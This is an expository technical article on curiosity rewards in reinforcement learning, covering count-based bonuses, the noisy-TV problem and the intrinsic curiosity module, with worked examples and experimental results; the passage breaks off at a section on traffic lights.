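# Curiosity rewards in learned and random feature spaces: the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation

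## Why agents are rewarded for surprise, and how noise misleads them (to 2016)

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A curiosity reward is an extra reward that the program gives itself when it meets something it cannot yet predict. It is meant to keep the program exploring when the task provides no reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber described systems of this kind in 1990. A year later, he pointed out that a program rewarded for surprise can get stuck watching a source of purely random events, because they never become predictable.

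Two later methods try to avoid this. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the intrinsic curiosity module, which predicts only the features of a scene that help to identify the program's own actions. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation, in which one network learns to copy the output of a second, random network instead of predicting the future. Both methods address difficulties that were already familiar by 2016.

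### Agents, returns and sparse rewards

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. In a video game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one playthrough of the game, from the start to the loss of the last life.

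An agent learns by changing its policy to raise the return, the sum of future rewards. Most algorithms discount that sum, multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and one 300 steps away for about 5 percent.

An agent must therefore choose at every step between acting on what it has learned and trying something else to learn more. Strehl and Littman (2008) call this choice the exploration–exploitation dilemma in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*. The usual approach is a crude one in which the agent takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. This works well enough when random actions soon lead to a reward. When rewards are sparse, the agent may act for millions of steps without receiving any, which leaves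 the algorithm with no signal for improving the policy.

Exploration bonuses change the reward instead of the rule for acting. At time t the agent learns from the total

r = e + i,

where e is the extrinsic reward, the one that the environment gives, and i is the bonus, or intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. The learning algorithm treats the sum like any other reward. Everything then depends on what i measures.

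### Counting visits

With a count-based bonus, an agent counts the number of times n it has visited each state, or taken each action there, and receives a reward that shrinks as n grows, commonly 1/n or 1/√n. After 100 visits, 1/n is 0.01 and 1/√n is 0.1. The slower rate has a statistical basis, since the uncertainty of an average over n samples also shrinks as 1/√n. Strehl and Littman built an algorithm on it and proved that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts appreciably worse than the best possible policy stays below a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and a few other quantities. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no bonus shrinking as fast as 1/n can guarantee this, because the agent stops exploring too early.

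Tallies are of little use on images. Two frames of a video game seldom agree in every pixel, so almost every frame has a count of zero and all of them look equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which assigns a probability to each frame on the basis of the frames before it. Let p be the probability of a frame before the model has learned from it, and p′ the probability of the same frame straight afterwards. If the model were simply counting, p would equal N/T and p′ would equal (N + 1)/(T + 1), for some count N and some total T. Solving the two equations for N gives

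N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p).

Suppose the frame's probability p is 0.01. If seeing the frame once raises p to 0.0198, the pseudo-count N is 1 and the frame is nearly new. If it raises p only to 0.0101, N is 99. The pseudo-count thus depends on both the frame's initial probability and how much the model still has to learn from it.

The density model in these experiments was simple and predicted each pixel from its neighbours in frames shrunk to 42 by 42 grey pixels. Even so, in Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, though at a fraction of its size. Across 60 Atari games, agents with a bonus of 1/√N did better by the end of training than agents without a bonus. A bonus of 1/N did poorly, perhaps because it shrinks too quickly.

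### Paying for prediction error

Another family of bonuses uses prediction error instead of counts. The agent trains a forward model, a network that predicts the next state, or features of it, from the current state and the action, and the bonus is the size of the model's error. Transitions that the agent has tried many times become predictable and no longer earn a bonus. Schmidhuber's 1990 system worked this way. He built it on the assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high, which he called optimistic in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008).

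Stadie, Levine and Abbeel (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Deep Predictive Models*, applied the idea to Atari games. When their model predicted raw pixels, the bonus was nearly the same at most time steps. They therefore compressed each frame with an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a short vector and can rebuild the image from it, and had the forward model predict the vector. The bonus was the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors, divided by the largest error so far and reduced over time. On 7 of 14 games, agents learned faster with this bonus than with any of the three rival exploration strategies. It lowered the score on Q\*bert, where the background colour changes after the first level. The forward model adapted slowly, so almost every state then earned the same bonus.

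Stadie and colleagues also acknowledged that their bonus treats every prediction error as a flaw in the model, an assumption that fails when the environment is random.

### The coin and the television

A coin is enough to show the failure. Give the agent an action that flips a fair coin, with outcome 0 or 1, and let the forward model predict a number q for the result. Half the time the squared error is q² and half the time it is (1 − q)². The average is

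(q − 0.5)² + 0.25.

Training moves q towards 0.5, which removes the first term but not the 0.25. A fully trained model predicts 0.5 and misses by 0.5 on every flip, so the agent keeps getting a reward of 0.25 per flip for ever. With a door that always opens when pushed, if the error starts at 1 and halves with every push, the rewards never total more than 2. Flipping the coin at every step, with γ = 0.99, has a discounted value of 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. An agent that maximises its return will therefore keep flipping the coin, and a better learning algorithm will only make it start sooner.

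The term (q − 0.5)² is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce. The term 0.25 is aleatoric uncertainty, which is due to randomness and which no amount of data removes. An exploration bonus should reward only epistemic uncertainty, but a forward model's error contains both, and we can't tell from a single error how much of each it contains.

This is the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent comes across a television showing static and stays there. The term now covers any source of endless unpredictable observations that holds such an agent's attention. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, whose pixels no model will predict and whose motion makes no difference to the agent. Leaves are passive noise, which continues whatever the agent does. The coin that the agent flips and a television whose channel it can change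 are action-triggered noise, which produces surprises only when the agent acts. Counting visits doesn't solve the problem, because every screenful of static is a state the agent has never visited.

Error can also persist despite further training when the forward model is too small for its task or lacks some of the information it needs. Burda and colleagues list this cause separately from randomness, but it has the same effect on the agent.

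### Paying for progress

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. Learning progress on an event is the model's error before it learns from a new observation minus its error afterwards. For the trained coin model, that is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the coin no longer gives any reward. A dark room gives no reward either, because the error there soon drops to zero and can't fall further.

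In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), a second network learned to estimate how large the forward model's error would be, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate after each observation. The test world had 100 states, and its reactions were partly random and partly fixed. With this reward, the agent reduced the model's error on the fixed reactions up to ten times faster than random search did. The experiment compared the agent only with random search, not with an agent that seeks out error, so it does not show how much of the gain came from avoiding the noise.

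Learning progress took too much computation to measure on large problems. Schmidhuber (2010) explained in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that a proper measurement requires running both the old and new models over the agent's entire history. One such check takes time proportional to the length of the history, so checking at every step of a run of T steps takes time proportional to T². This is impractical for an agent that trains on 100 million frames. Practical systems, including the one of 1991, approximated the measurement using only part of the history. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues still wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

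Some kinds of learning progress can be measured with little extra computation. The pseudo-count N is built on one of them, the rise in a density model's probability for a frame from p to p′ after the model sees it once. Bellemare and colleagues proved that this gain, measured as log p′ − log p, is never larger than 1/N, and they computed it on Atari. But a density model estimates how common a frame is, not what an action will lead to, so their result did not make progress any easier to measure for a forward model.

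### Montezuma's Revenge

Most of the debate about exploration bonuses has centered on one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. It has three levels of 24 rooms each, laid out as a pyramid and full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and carry it back to one of two doors. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues estimate that an agent moving at random finds the first key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million. Every method that Stadie and colleagues tested on the game scored 0.

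The keys also require planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any door but works only once. The room that completes the level lies behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys for them and walk past two other doors that are easier to find and would earn an immediate reward.

Scores on this game mean little unless the reader knows which test rule was used. Atari games are almost entirely deterministic: the same moves from the start always produce the same result, so an agent can do well by memorising moves and ignoring the screen. To prevent this, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, recommended sticky actions. At each step, with probability 0.25, the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new choice. In Asterix, this rule cut the score of the Brute, a program that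 replays the best sequence it has found, from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns from the screen, fell from 3,501 to 3,123.

Sticky actions have the side effect of adding randomness to every game, which matters for curiosity. The forward model receives the action the agent chose, but the game does not always carry out that action. When a 0/1 outcome depends on whether it does, the average squared error cannot fall below 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19.

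Pseudo-counts set the scores that later methods had to beat. Bellemare and colleagues ran their agents with the same 0.25 chance of a repeated action. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and the agent without it had seen 2. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, still below the 4,753 that Burda and colleagues give for an average human player. The best return, 6,600, came from one run out of five. These scores also depended on the rest of the training setup. When the bonus was added to a different learning algorithm, A3C, the average score was 1,127 after 200 million frames, and only about 143 when losing a life counted as the end of an episode.

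Agents that learned from expert demonstrations reached human scores by 2018, but in tests without sticky actions. Before random network distillation appeared, no agent without demonstrations or access to the game's memory had exceeded the pseudo-count result, though several had matched it.

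## The intrinsic curiosity module, 2017

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) still rewards the agent for prediction error but changes what the agent has to predict. Pathak and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in August 2017. They looked for features that leave out irrelevant noise, instead of trying to measure learning progress. If the features φ contain no information about leaves moving in a breeze, a forward model that predicts φ can't make errors about the leaves, and the agent gets no bonus for watching them.

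### Three sources of change

Pathak and colleagues sort the things that can change an observation into three classes: things the agent can control, such as its own position; things it cannot control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else; and things it cannot control and that do not affect it, such as leaves moving in a breeze.

Pathak et al. argue that good features should represent what the agent can control and what can affect it, and ignore everything else. An agent has no use for information about things that never affect it, and keeping that information exposes it to prediction errors that never go away. For example, a driving agent can't control leaves moving in the wind or other vehicles, but its features should include the vehicles because it may hit one it can't see.

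The parts of an image that belong to each class differ between environments, so Pathak and colleagues wanted to learn the features instead of designing them by hand. They trained the features on the record of its own actions that every agent already has. To infer an action from the states before and after it, a network must register something the action changed, but it does not need to register anything else.

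Training features to predict the agent's actions should make them represent things the agent controls, but is less likely to make them represent things that only affect it. The movements of another driver's car, for example, seldom reveal what the agent has just done. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a follow-up that Pathak co-wrote, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that such features may miss important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

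### From two frames to a bonus

The module consists of an encoder, an inverse-dynamics model and a forward model, all neural networks. The sizes below are those Pathak and colleagues used for VizDoom, a research version of the 3D shooting game Doom.

Each frame is shrunk to 42 by 42 grey pixels, and the state s is the current frame and the three before it, so that motion is visible. The encoder φ has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image. Each layer roughly halves the height and width, from 42 to 21, 11, 6 and then 3. The last layer has 32 filters, so the features φ(s) are a vector of 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 numbers.

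After the agent takes an action a, the game returns a new state s′, and the same encoder computes φ(s′). The inverse-dynamics model receives both feature vectors, but not the action, and outputs a probability for each of the four possible actions. Its loss is

L_I = −ln(probability given to the action that the agent took).

If the model gives the right action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives each of the four actions equal probability, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training changes both the inverse-dynamics model and the encoder to reduce this loss, which is how the encoder learns what to extract from an image.

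The forward model works in the other direction. It receives φ(s) and the action a, and outputs φ̂, a prediction of the next features. Its loss is half the squared distance between prediction and outcome, summed over all 288 features:

L_F = ½ ‖φ̂ − φ(s′)‖².

The bonus is the same quantity multiplied by a positive constant η, which sets its scale:

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂ − φ(s′)‖².

The policy therefore learns to raise the very error that the forward model learns to lower.

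The policy is a separate network with its own convolutional layers and a memory, trained with the A3C algorithm on twenty copies of the game at once. A single objective covers all the networks, which learn together to minimise

−λ E[Σ r] + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F.

Here E[Σ r] is the agent's expected return under its current policy, where r is the sum of extrinsic reward and bonus. The minus sign means that minimising the expression raises the return. Pathak and colleagues set λ, the weight on the return, to 0.1. They set β to 0.2, so the inverse loss counts four times as much as the forward loss.

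### Why the encoder does not collapse

An encoder trained only to make its own features predictable can succeed by mapping every image to the same vector c. The forward model can then output c every time, which makes L_F exactly zero. The bonus is also zero everywhere in the environment, so the agent has no reason to explore.

Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had already encountered this problem in robotics, in *Learning to Poke by Poking*. Their robot poked objects on a table more than 100,000 times, and they trained a network on the images before and after each poke. They pointed out that training features on prediction loss alone drives them all to zero, and that requiring the network to infer the poke from the features prevents this. Pulkit Agrawal, the first author, later co-wrote the 2017 paper, which used the forward model's error as the agent's reward, whereas the robot's forward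 model had served only to improve the features.

The inverse loss discourages collapse. If every image has the same features, the inverse-dynamics model receives the same input after every action and can at best predict the action from how often the agent takes each one. With four equally common actions, L_I is then 1.39, and the two losses contribute 0.8 × 1.39 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.11 to the objective. With an encoder that lets the model identify every action, they contribute 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × L_F, which is smaller when L_F is below about 5.5. The objective therefore favors the informative encoder even if its features are somewhat hard to predict.

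Collapse can also be partial. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) analyses a case in which two actions lead from the same state to different outcomes, but the encoder maps both outcomes to the same features. The forward model can predict those features perfectly, so this error does not raise its loss. The inverse-dynamics model's loss does rise, because it cannot infer from identical features which action was taken.

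In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) tested the same pair of losses on recorded data from four simulated control tasks, in which a planner used the learned features to reach a goal. Planning succeeded far more often with the inverse loss than without it. In a block-pushing task, a linear readout fitted to the features explained 99 percent of the variation in the agent's position when training included the inverse loss, and 29 percent when it did not. Without the inverse loss, the features rarely collapsed completely, but they collapsed enough to be poor for planning.

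The inverse loss does not fix the overall scale of the features, because the inverse-dynamics model can make up for small features with large weights. If the features shrink, the squared error shrinks too, and so does the bonus. In the follow-up study, Burda and colleagues normalised the features to keep the bonus on a consistent scale.

### A position and a random pixel

A small example shows how the learned features leave out noise. Let the state be a pair (x, n), where x is the agent's position on a line and n is a pixel set randomly to 0 or 1 at each step. The agent has two actions, left and right, which change x by −1 and +1. Neither affects the pixel.

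Suppose first that the forward model predicts the raw state. It soon learns that moving right adds 1 to x, and its error on the position goes to zero. The pixel is unpredictable, like the coin, so its squared error stays at 0.25 and the agent keeps receiving a bonus of (η/2) × 0.25 at every step.

Now let the encoder output two features, x and v·n, where v is a weight that training can change. With v = 1 the encoder passes the pixel on unaltered, and with v = 0 it drops it. The inverse-dynamics model only has to compare the two positions: if x went up, the agent moved right. It infers every action correctly whatever v is, so L_I can reach zero with or without the pixel. The forward model's best prediction for the second feature is v/2, which misses by v/2 every time, so L_F is v²/8. With β = 0.2, the two losses together contribute

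0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × v²/8 = v²/40,

which is smallest at v = 0. The bonus at that point is zero. While v is above zero, the bonus is ηv²/8, so it fades as the encoder learns to drop the pixel.

The inverse loss gives the encoder no reason to keep the pixel, and the forward loss penalizes keeping it. Pathak and colleagues explain the filtering by saying that the encoder has no incentive to represent what the agent's actions don't influence. That is true of the inverse loss, but without the forward loss, the inverse loss would be just as low with v = 1, and the bonus would still contain the noise.

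Ivashkov and colleagues ran an experiment close to this example. Their images showed two dots, one that moved according to the action and one that moved at random. After training with both losses, the encoder's features had dropped the random dot. The encoder could use 64 numbers to describe each image, but the features varied in essentially two directions, which matches the two coordinates of the controlled dot.

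The argument depends on the pixel's flicker being independent of the agent's action. If moving right also made the pixel flicker, the flicker would be evidence about what the agent did. An agent that can turn on the noise itself is a harder case, which the 2017 experiments did not include.

### Finding the vest in VizDoom

The main test was a navigation task in VizDoom. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent sees it in first person. The agent can move forward, turn left or right, or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a vest at a fixed location and nothing otherwise. An episode ends when the agent reaches the vest or after 2,100 steps.

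Pathak and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task by changing where the agent started. In the "dense" setting, it started at random in one of 17 places, some of them near the vest. In the "sparse" setting, it always started in a room 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and in the "very sparse" setting, 350 steps away. They tested ICM, A3C without a bonus, and a version of the module that had no inverse-dynamics model and predicted the pixels of the next frame. They ran each algorithm three times per setting.

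In the dense setting, the agent with ICM learned much faster than A3C alone and also outperformed pixel prediction. The researchers suggest that varied starting rooms made the pixel model's task harder by exposing it to more wall textures. In the sparse setting, where the agent started 270 steps from the goal, A3C failed, while both kinds of curiosity solved the task at a similar speed, so inverse-dynamics features were not essential. They mattered at 350 steps, where A3C and pixel prediction never succeeded and the ICM agent reached a perfect score in 66 percent of runs, or two of three.

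The team replaced the bonus with random numbers drawn from several distributions to test whether it carried information or merely changed the agent's usual behavior. None of the agents trained with random numbers found the vest in the sparse setting.

Pathak and colleagues also compared ICM with VIME, a 2016 method that rewards an agent for observations that change its beliefs about how the environment works. In the sparse setting, ICM had a mean score of 100 percent, while VIME had a mean of 46.1 percent and a median of 27.1 percent. ICM was trained with A3C and VIME with TRPO, but this difference probably did not favour ICM, because without any bonus TRPO averaged 26 percent and A3C scored 0.

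The VIME and TRPO results, however, came from another group. *EX2* (Fu, Co-Reyes and Levine, 2017) gives slightly different averages for them, 44.3 and 25.0 percent, and reports 78.8 percent for the better version of its own method, which rewards states that a classifier can easily tell apart from earlier ones. The paper also describes starting the agent in the room farthest from the goal, which was the very sparse setting in the ICM tests. If both descriptions are accurate, VIME faced a longer route than the ICM agent that scored 100 percent, and the gap between the methods is smaller than it looks.

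*Using State Predictions for Value Regularization in Curiosity Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Brunner, Fritsche and colleagues, 2018) repeated the sparse VizDoom task, again with three runs per method. ICM learned the task faster than a variant in which the policy and the module shared one encoder. In two flat mazes, the shared-encoder variant learned faster. The best route through the larger maze took 50 steps, and of the two agents, only the shared-encoder one learned to reach the goal in the training time allowed.

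The group also tracked the forward model's error, using an extended version of the shared-encoder agent. The error fell during training in the mazes but hardly changed in VizDoom. The bonus should fade as the agent gets to know the map. The encoder may be part of the reason it didn't, because the encoder keeps changing during training, which changes the features the forward model has to predict. The measurement came from a modified agent, so it does not show that the original module behaved the same way.

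The comparison with pixel prediction gives little evidence about whether inverse-dynamics features are better than other compact features, because Stadie and colleagues had already shown that raw pixels are a poor basis for curiosity. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 kinds of bonus on agents that learn a model of their environment and practise inside that model. Prediction error in the model's own compact features, a stronger rival than pixel prediction, produced an average gain of 17.7 percent across nine settings, against 12.8 percent for ICM. The tests did not add distracting noise, though, so they did not measure the benefit that inverse-dynamics features were designed to bring.

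### White noise over 40 percent of the screen

Pathak and colleagues tested that benefit in 2017. They replaced a fixed region of the VizDoom image, 40 percent of its area, with white noise and repeated the sparse task. The ICM agent still reached a perfect score. The agent trained with pixel prediction, which had solved the task without the noise, did much worse.

In a 42 by 42 image, 40 percent is about 700 pixels. If each took a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, even a perfect model would have an average squared error of 1/12 per pixel, or about 59 per frame. The error from a corridor the agent has never seen has to be large enough to detect despite this noise.

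The noise filled the same part of the screen wherever the agent went and whatever it did, so it added about the same amount to the pixel error in every state. It could mask the signal from new places, but it could not draw the agent to one spot. A television in one room of the map, or a button that produced static, would have tested whether the agent gets stuck. The result shows that inverse-dynamics features can filter out a large amount of irrelevant change, but it is little evidence that they keep an agent from getting stuck watching a source of noise, the behavior that gave the noisy-TV problem its name.

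### Exploring without a score

Pathak and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone. In VizDoom, such an agent learned to follow corridors and move from room to room, and it often crossed the whole map, where the farthest rooms were more than 250 steps away. Agents that moved at random tended to get stuck against walls. The evidence is a few maps showing which rooms the agents visited, with no average over many runs.

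The skill carried over to a new map. The researchers trained an agent on one map without extrinsic reward, then moved it to the very sparse task, which has a different layout and wall textures, and gave it the reward for reaching the vest. It learned faster and ended with a higher score than an ICM agent trained from scratch. An agent pretrained the same way but with a pixel-prediction bonus failed completely.

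The paper's best-known result comes from the Nintendo game Super Mario Bros., in which Mario runs to the right through a level full of enemies, pipes and pits. The agent had 14 actions, and a long jump required it to choose the same one up to 12 times in a row. With no reward from the game, it learned to get through more than 30 percent of Level 1 and to dodge and kill enemies on the way. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only the start of the level, which it can already predict, so it gets more bonus by staying alive. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) later matched the 30 percent with its own implementation of ICM.

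The way episodes end may have helped the agent. In the follow-up study, Burda and colleagues pointed out that telling an agent when its game is over can leak information about the real goal. If every step brings a small positive reward and death stops the rewards, an agent learns to survive even if it isn't seeking new places. They said that earlier experiments without extrinsic rewards had neglected this. Their agents still avoided dying when the end-of-game signal was withheld, which supports the original explanation.

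Progress in Level 1 stopped at a pit 38 percent of the way through. Crossing it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that gets any part wrong falls in and dies, so it never receives a bonus for reaching the far side. Pathak and colleagues regard this as a problem more for policy learning than for curiosity. The follow-up study by Burda and colleagues gives this view some support. They used a different learning algorithm, random features and 2,048 copies of the game at once, and their agent discovered 11 levels without extrinsic rewards.

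### When the bonus runs out

Pathak and colleagues then tried the Level 1 agent on the next two levels. They ran it first without further training, then after more training on the new level, still with the bonus as the only reward. For comparison, they trained other agents on the new levels from scratch. The table gives the average distance each agent covered. An iteration is one unit of training.

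| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| New level only, longer training | 455.5 (3.5 million) | 42.2 (5 million) |

Level 3 takes place in daylight, like Level 1, and the agent could immediately use what it had learned on Level 1. Level 2 is dark, and the agent got almost nowhere until it had trained there. After that training, it did slightly better on average than an agent that had spent 3.5 million iterations on Level 2 alone, though the difference is well within the margins of error. The agent with experience of Level 1 also passed a distance of 600 more often, 43 percent of the time against 28 percent.

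On Level 3, the agent got worse with more training. Its average distance fell from 319.3 to 97.5, and the share of attempts that passed a distance of 200 dropped from 50 percent to 1.5 percent. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent reached a point it could not get past. It could already predict everything before that point, so the bonus fell almost to zero. With hardly any reward to guide further updates, the policy slowly degenerated, which they compare to boredom.

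This is the reverse of the coin example. The forward model worked as intended and the bonus disappeared, but the agent had no other reward to preserve what it had learned. Pathak and colleagues acknowledged a related limit in environments with few chances for interaction. They suggested that an agent could store these rare interactions in memory and use them to guide its exploration, but left the idea for later work.

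## What inverse-dynamics features fail to filter and what they discard, 2018 onward

In 2018, Burda and colleagues tested inverse-dynamics features against noise that the agent can trigger, by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. The test was part of a study of 54 environments, in most of which agents learned from curiosity alone. Theorists have since shown that inverse-dynamics features can also discard information the agent needs.

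### Four kinds of features in 54 environments

The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of a 3D maze. Outside a few experiments, the agents received no extrinsic reward and no signal that a game had ended. The bonus was always the error of a forward model, but the researchers had it predict different things, including raw pixels, inverse-dynamics features, the output of a variational autoencoder and random features, which come from an encoder that keeps its random initial weights. Unlike random network distillation, the random-features method still needs a forward model.

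Burda and colleagues wanted features to be compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features are few and leave out irrelevant detail, which makes them easier to predict. Sufficient features contain everything important, so the agent earns a bonus for exploring all of it. Stable features do not change during training, so the forward model has a fixed target. None of the four kinds of features clearly meets all three criteria.

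| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autoencoder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Random | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |

Training the encoder in advance would make learned features stable, but it requires training images, and an agent that collects them by acting at random sees mostly the start of a game.

Burda and colleagues judged the agents by game score, which the agents never received as a reward. Pixels worked badly everywhere, and autoencoder features did no better than inverse-dynamics or random features. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 percent. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55 percent of the games, or about 26 of 48, but two equally good methods could easily differ by that much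 through chance. The researchers suggest that Atari screens are simple enough for a random encoder to preserve the relevant information, and that the forward model benefits from a fixed target.

A game's score is only a rough measure of exploration. In Breakout, the patterns of remaining bricks become more varied as the ball knocks bricks out of the wall, and losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. A curious agent therefore scores points while looking for new patterns. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, score and curiosity were poorly aligned or the agent explored badly, and it could do worse than random play.

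Learned features had a clearer advantage when agents moved to new levels of Super Mario Bros. Burda and colleagues trained agents on Level 1-1, then on another level, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. The earlier training helped with both random and inverse-dynamics features when the new level had the same daylight colours, but only with inverse-dynamics features when it had night-time colours. (The 2018 paper numbers the daylight level 1-2 and the dark one 1-3, the reverse of the 2017 paper.) One plausible reason is that sky colour doesn't help infer an action, so inverse-dynamics training can discard it, while a random encoder still passes it on. The evidence is weak because it comes from only two pairs of levels, and the researchers asked for wider tests.

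### A television and a button

None of the games in the study showed the noisy-TV problem, so Burda and colleagues built an environment that would. They started with a nine-room maze and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, but agents given an additional curiosity bonus, with either random or inverse-dynamics features, typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, though some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

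Unlike random features, inverse-dynamics features have a mechanism for filtering out the television, but a small example shows why it fails here. An agent in a ring-shaped corridor can step left, step right, stay still or press a button. A screen visible from every cell shows channel 0 or 1. Pressing the button redraws the channel at random, so it changes half the time. The other actions leave the channel unchanged.

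If the features contain only the agent's position, the inverse-dynamics model recognises left and right but cannot separate stay from press, because neither moves the agent. When those two actions are equally common, the inverse loss on such steps is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms). Now let the features include the channel. On a quarter of these steps the channel changes, the agent must have pressed the button, and the loss is zero. On the other three quarters it stays the same, which means the agent stayed with probability 2/3 and pressed with probability 1/3. The average loss in that case is 0.637, so the loss over all stay and press steps is

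0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.637 ≈ 0.477.

Encoding the channel also raises the forward loss. After a press the channel is as unpredictable as the coin, so the squared error on it stays at 0.25 and L_F at 0.125. With the weights that Pathak and colleagues used and all four actions equally common, encoding the channel lowers the inverse part of the objective by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.216, or about 0.086, and raises the forward part by only 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.125, or about 0.006. Training therefore keeps the channel in the features. The agent then keeps receiving a bonus of η/8 for each press, even after the forward model has learned the ring and walking around it no longer brings any bonus.

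Shrinking the channel feature would reduce the forward loss, but the 2018 study normalises features, which undoes the shrinking. The incentive to encode the channel would also weaken if the agent pressed the button almost all the time, because its actions would be easy to guess. With 99 presses to every stay, encoding the channel would reduce the inverse loss by only about 0.007 nats, less than the forward loss it adds. Without such an extreme imbalance, the channel stays in the features.

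The maze resembles the ring in this respect. The agent could move forward, turn left, turn right, change the channel or do nothing. Only the picture on the television distinguished changing the channel from doing nothing.

### Places that look the same to the encoder

Inverse-dynamics features can also discard too much. Suppose the ring has no screen or button, its cells are numbered from 0 to 299, and the only actions are left, stay and right. Suppose also that the encoder outputs only the remainder after dividing the cell's number by 3. If the remainder is unchanged, the agent stayed. If it went from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0, the agent moved right, and any other change means it moved left. The inverse-dynamics model can therefore identify every action correctly, so L_I is zero.

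The forward model can also be perfect, because the current remainder and the action determine the next remainder. The agent can try all nine combinations of remainder and action within cells 0 to 3. After that, the forward error and the bonus are zero throughout the ring, although the agent has never entered 296 of the 300 cells.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) give a version with six cells and two actions in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. The underlying cause is that the inverse loss lets the encoder merge two states whenever no single state leads to both in one step. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) point this out in an earlier paper from the same group at Microsoft Research, *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. Cells 5 and 7 need different features because an agent in cell 6 can reach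 either in one step. No cell leads to both 5 and 8 in one step, so the inverse-dynamics model never has to tell them apart.

Merging states can make an agent permanently miss part of its environment. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Henaff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a random starting state in which the inverse loss lets the encoder merge two final states. A policy trained to reach the merged state can then succeed every time while reaching only one of the two. Efroni and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the start and every transition are deterministic. Misra and colleagues caution that their worst-case argument does not show that curiosity methods fail in practice.

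Lamb and colleagues observed this merging with a real robot arm, which they moved at random among nine positions on a 3 by 3 grid, in front of a television, flashing lights, toy birds and passing people. An encoder trained with a one-step inverse model ignored the background, but it also merged the three positions in the middle row. A separate network trained to recover the arm's position was right 86.75 percent of the time using these features, and 99.83 percent of the time using features from the multi-step method that Lamb and colleagues proposed.

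Ivashkov and colleagues, however, found no merging in their images of a single moving dot. Their encoder mapped a grid of dot positions to nearly the same square grid in feature space, even though the losses did not require it. Convolutional networks tend to give similar features to similar images, which may favour such orderly maps where position changes smoothly. Both experiments trained the encoder on data collected in advance or at random, so neither measured how often states merge while a curious agent explores.

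### Traffic lights

Inverse-dynamics features are also likely to leave out things that affect the agent but that it cannot control, such as another driver's car or a traffic light.

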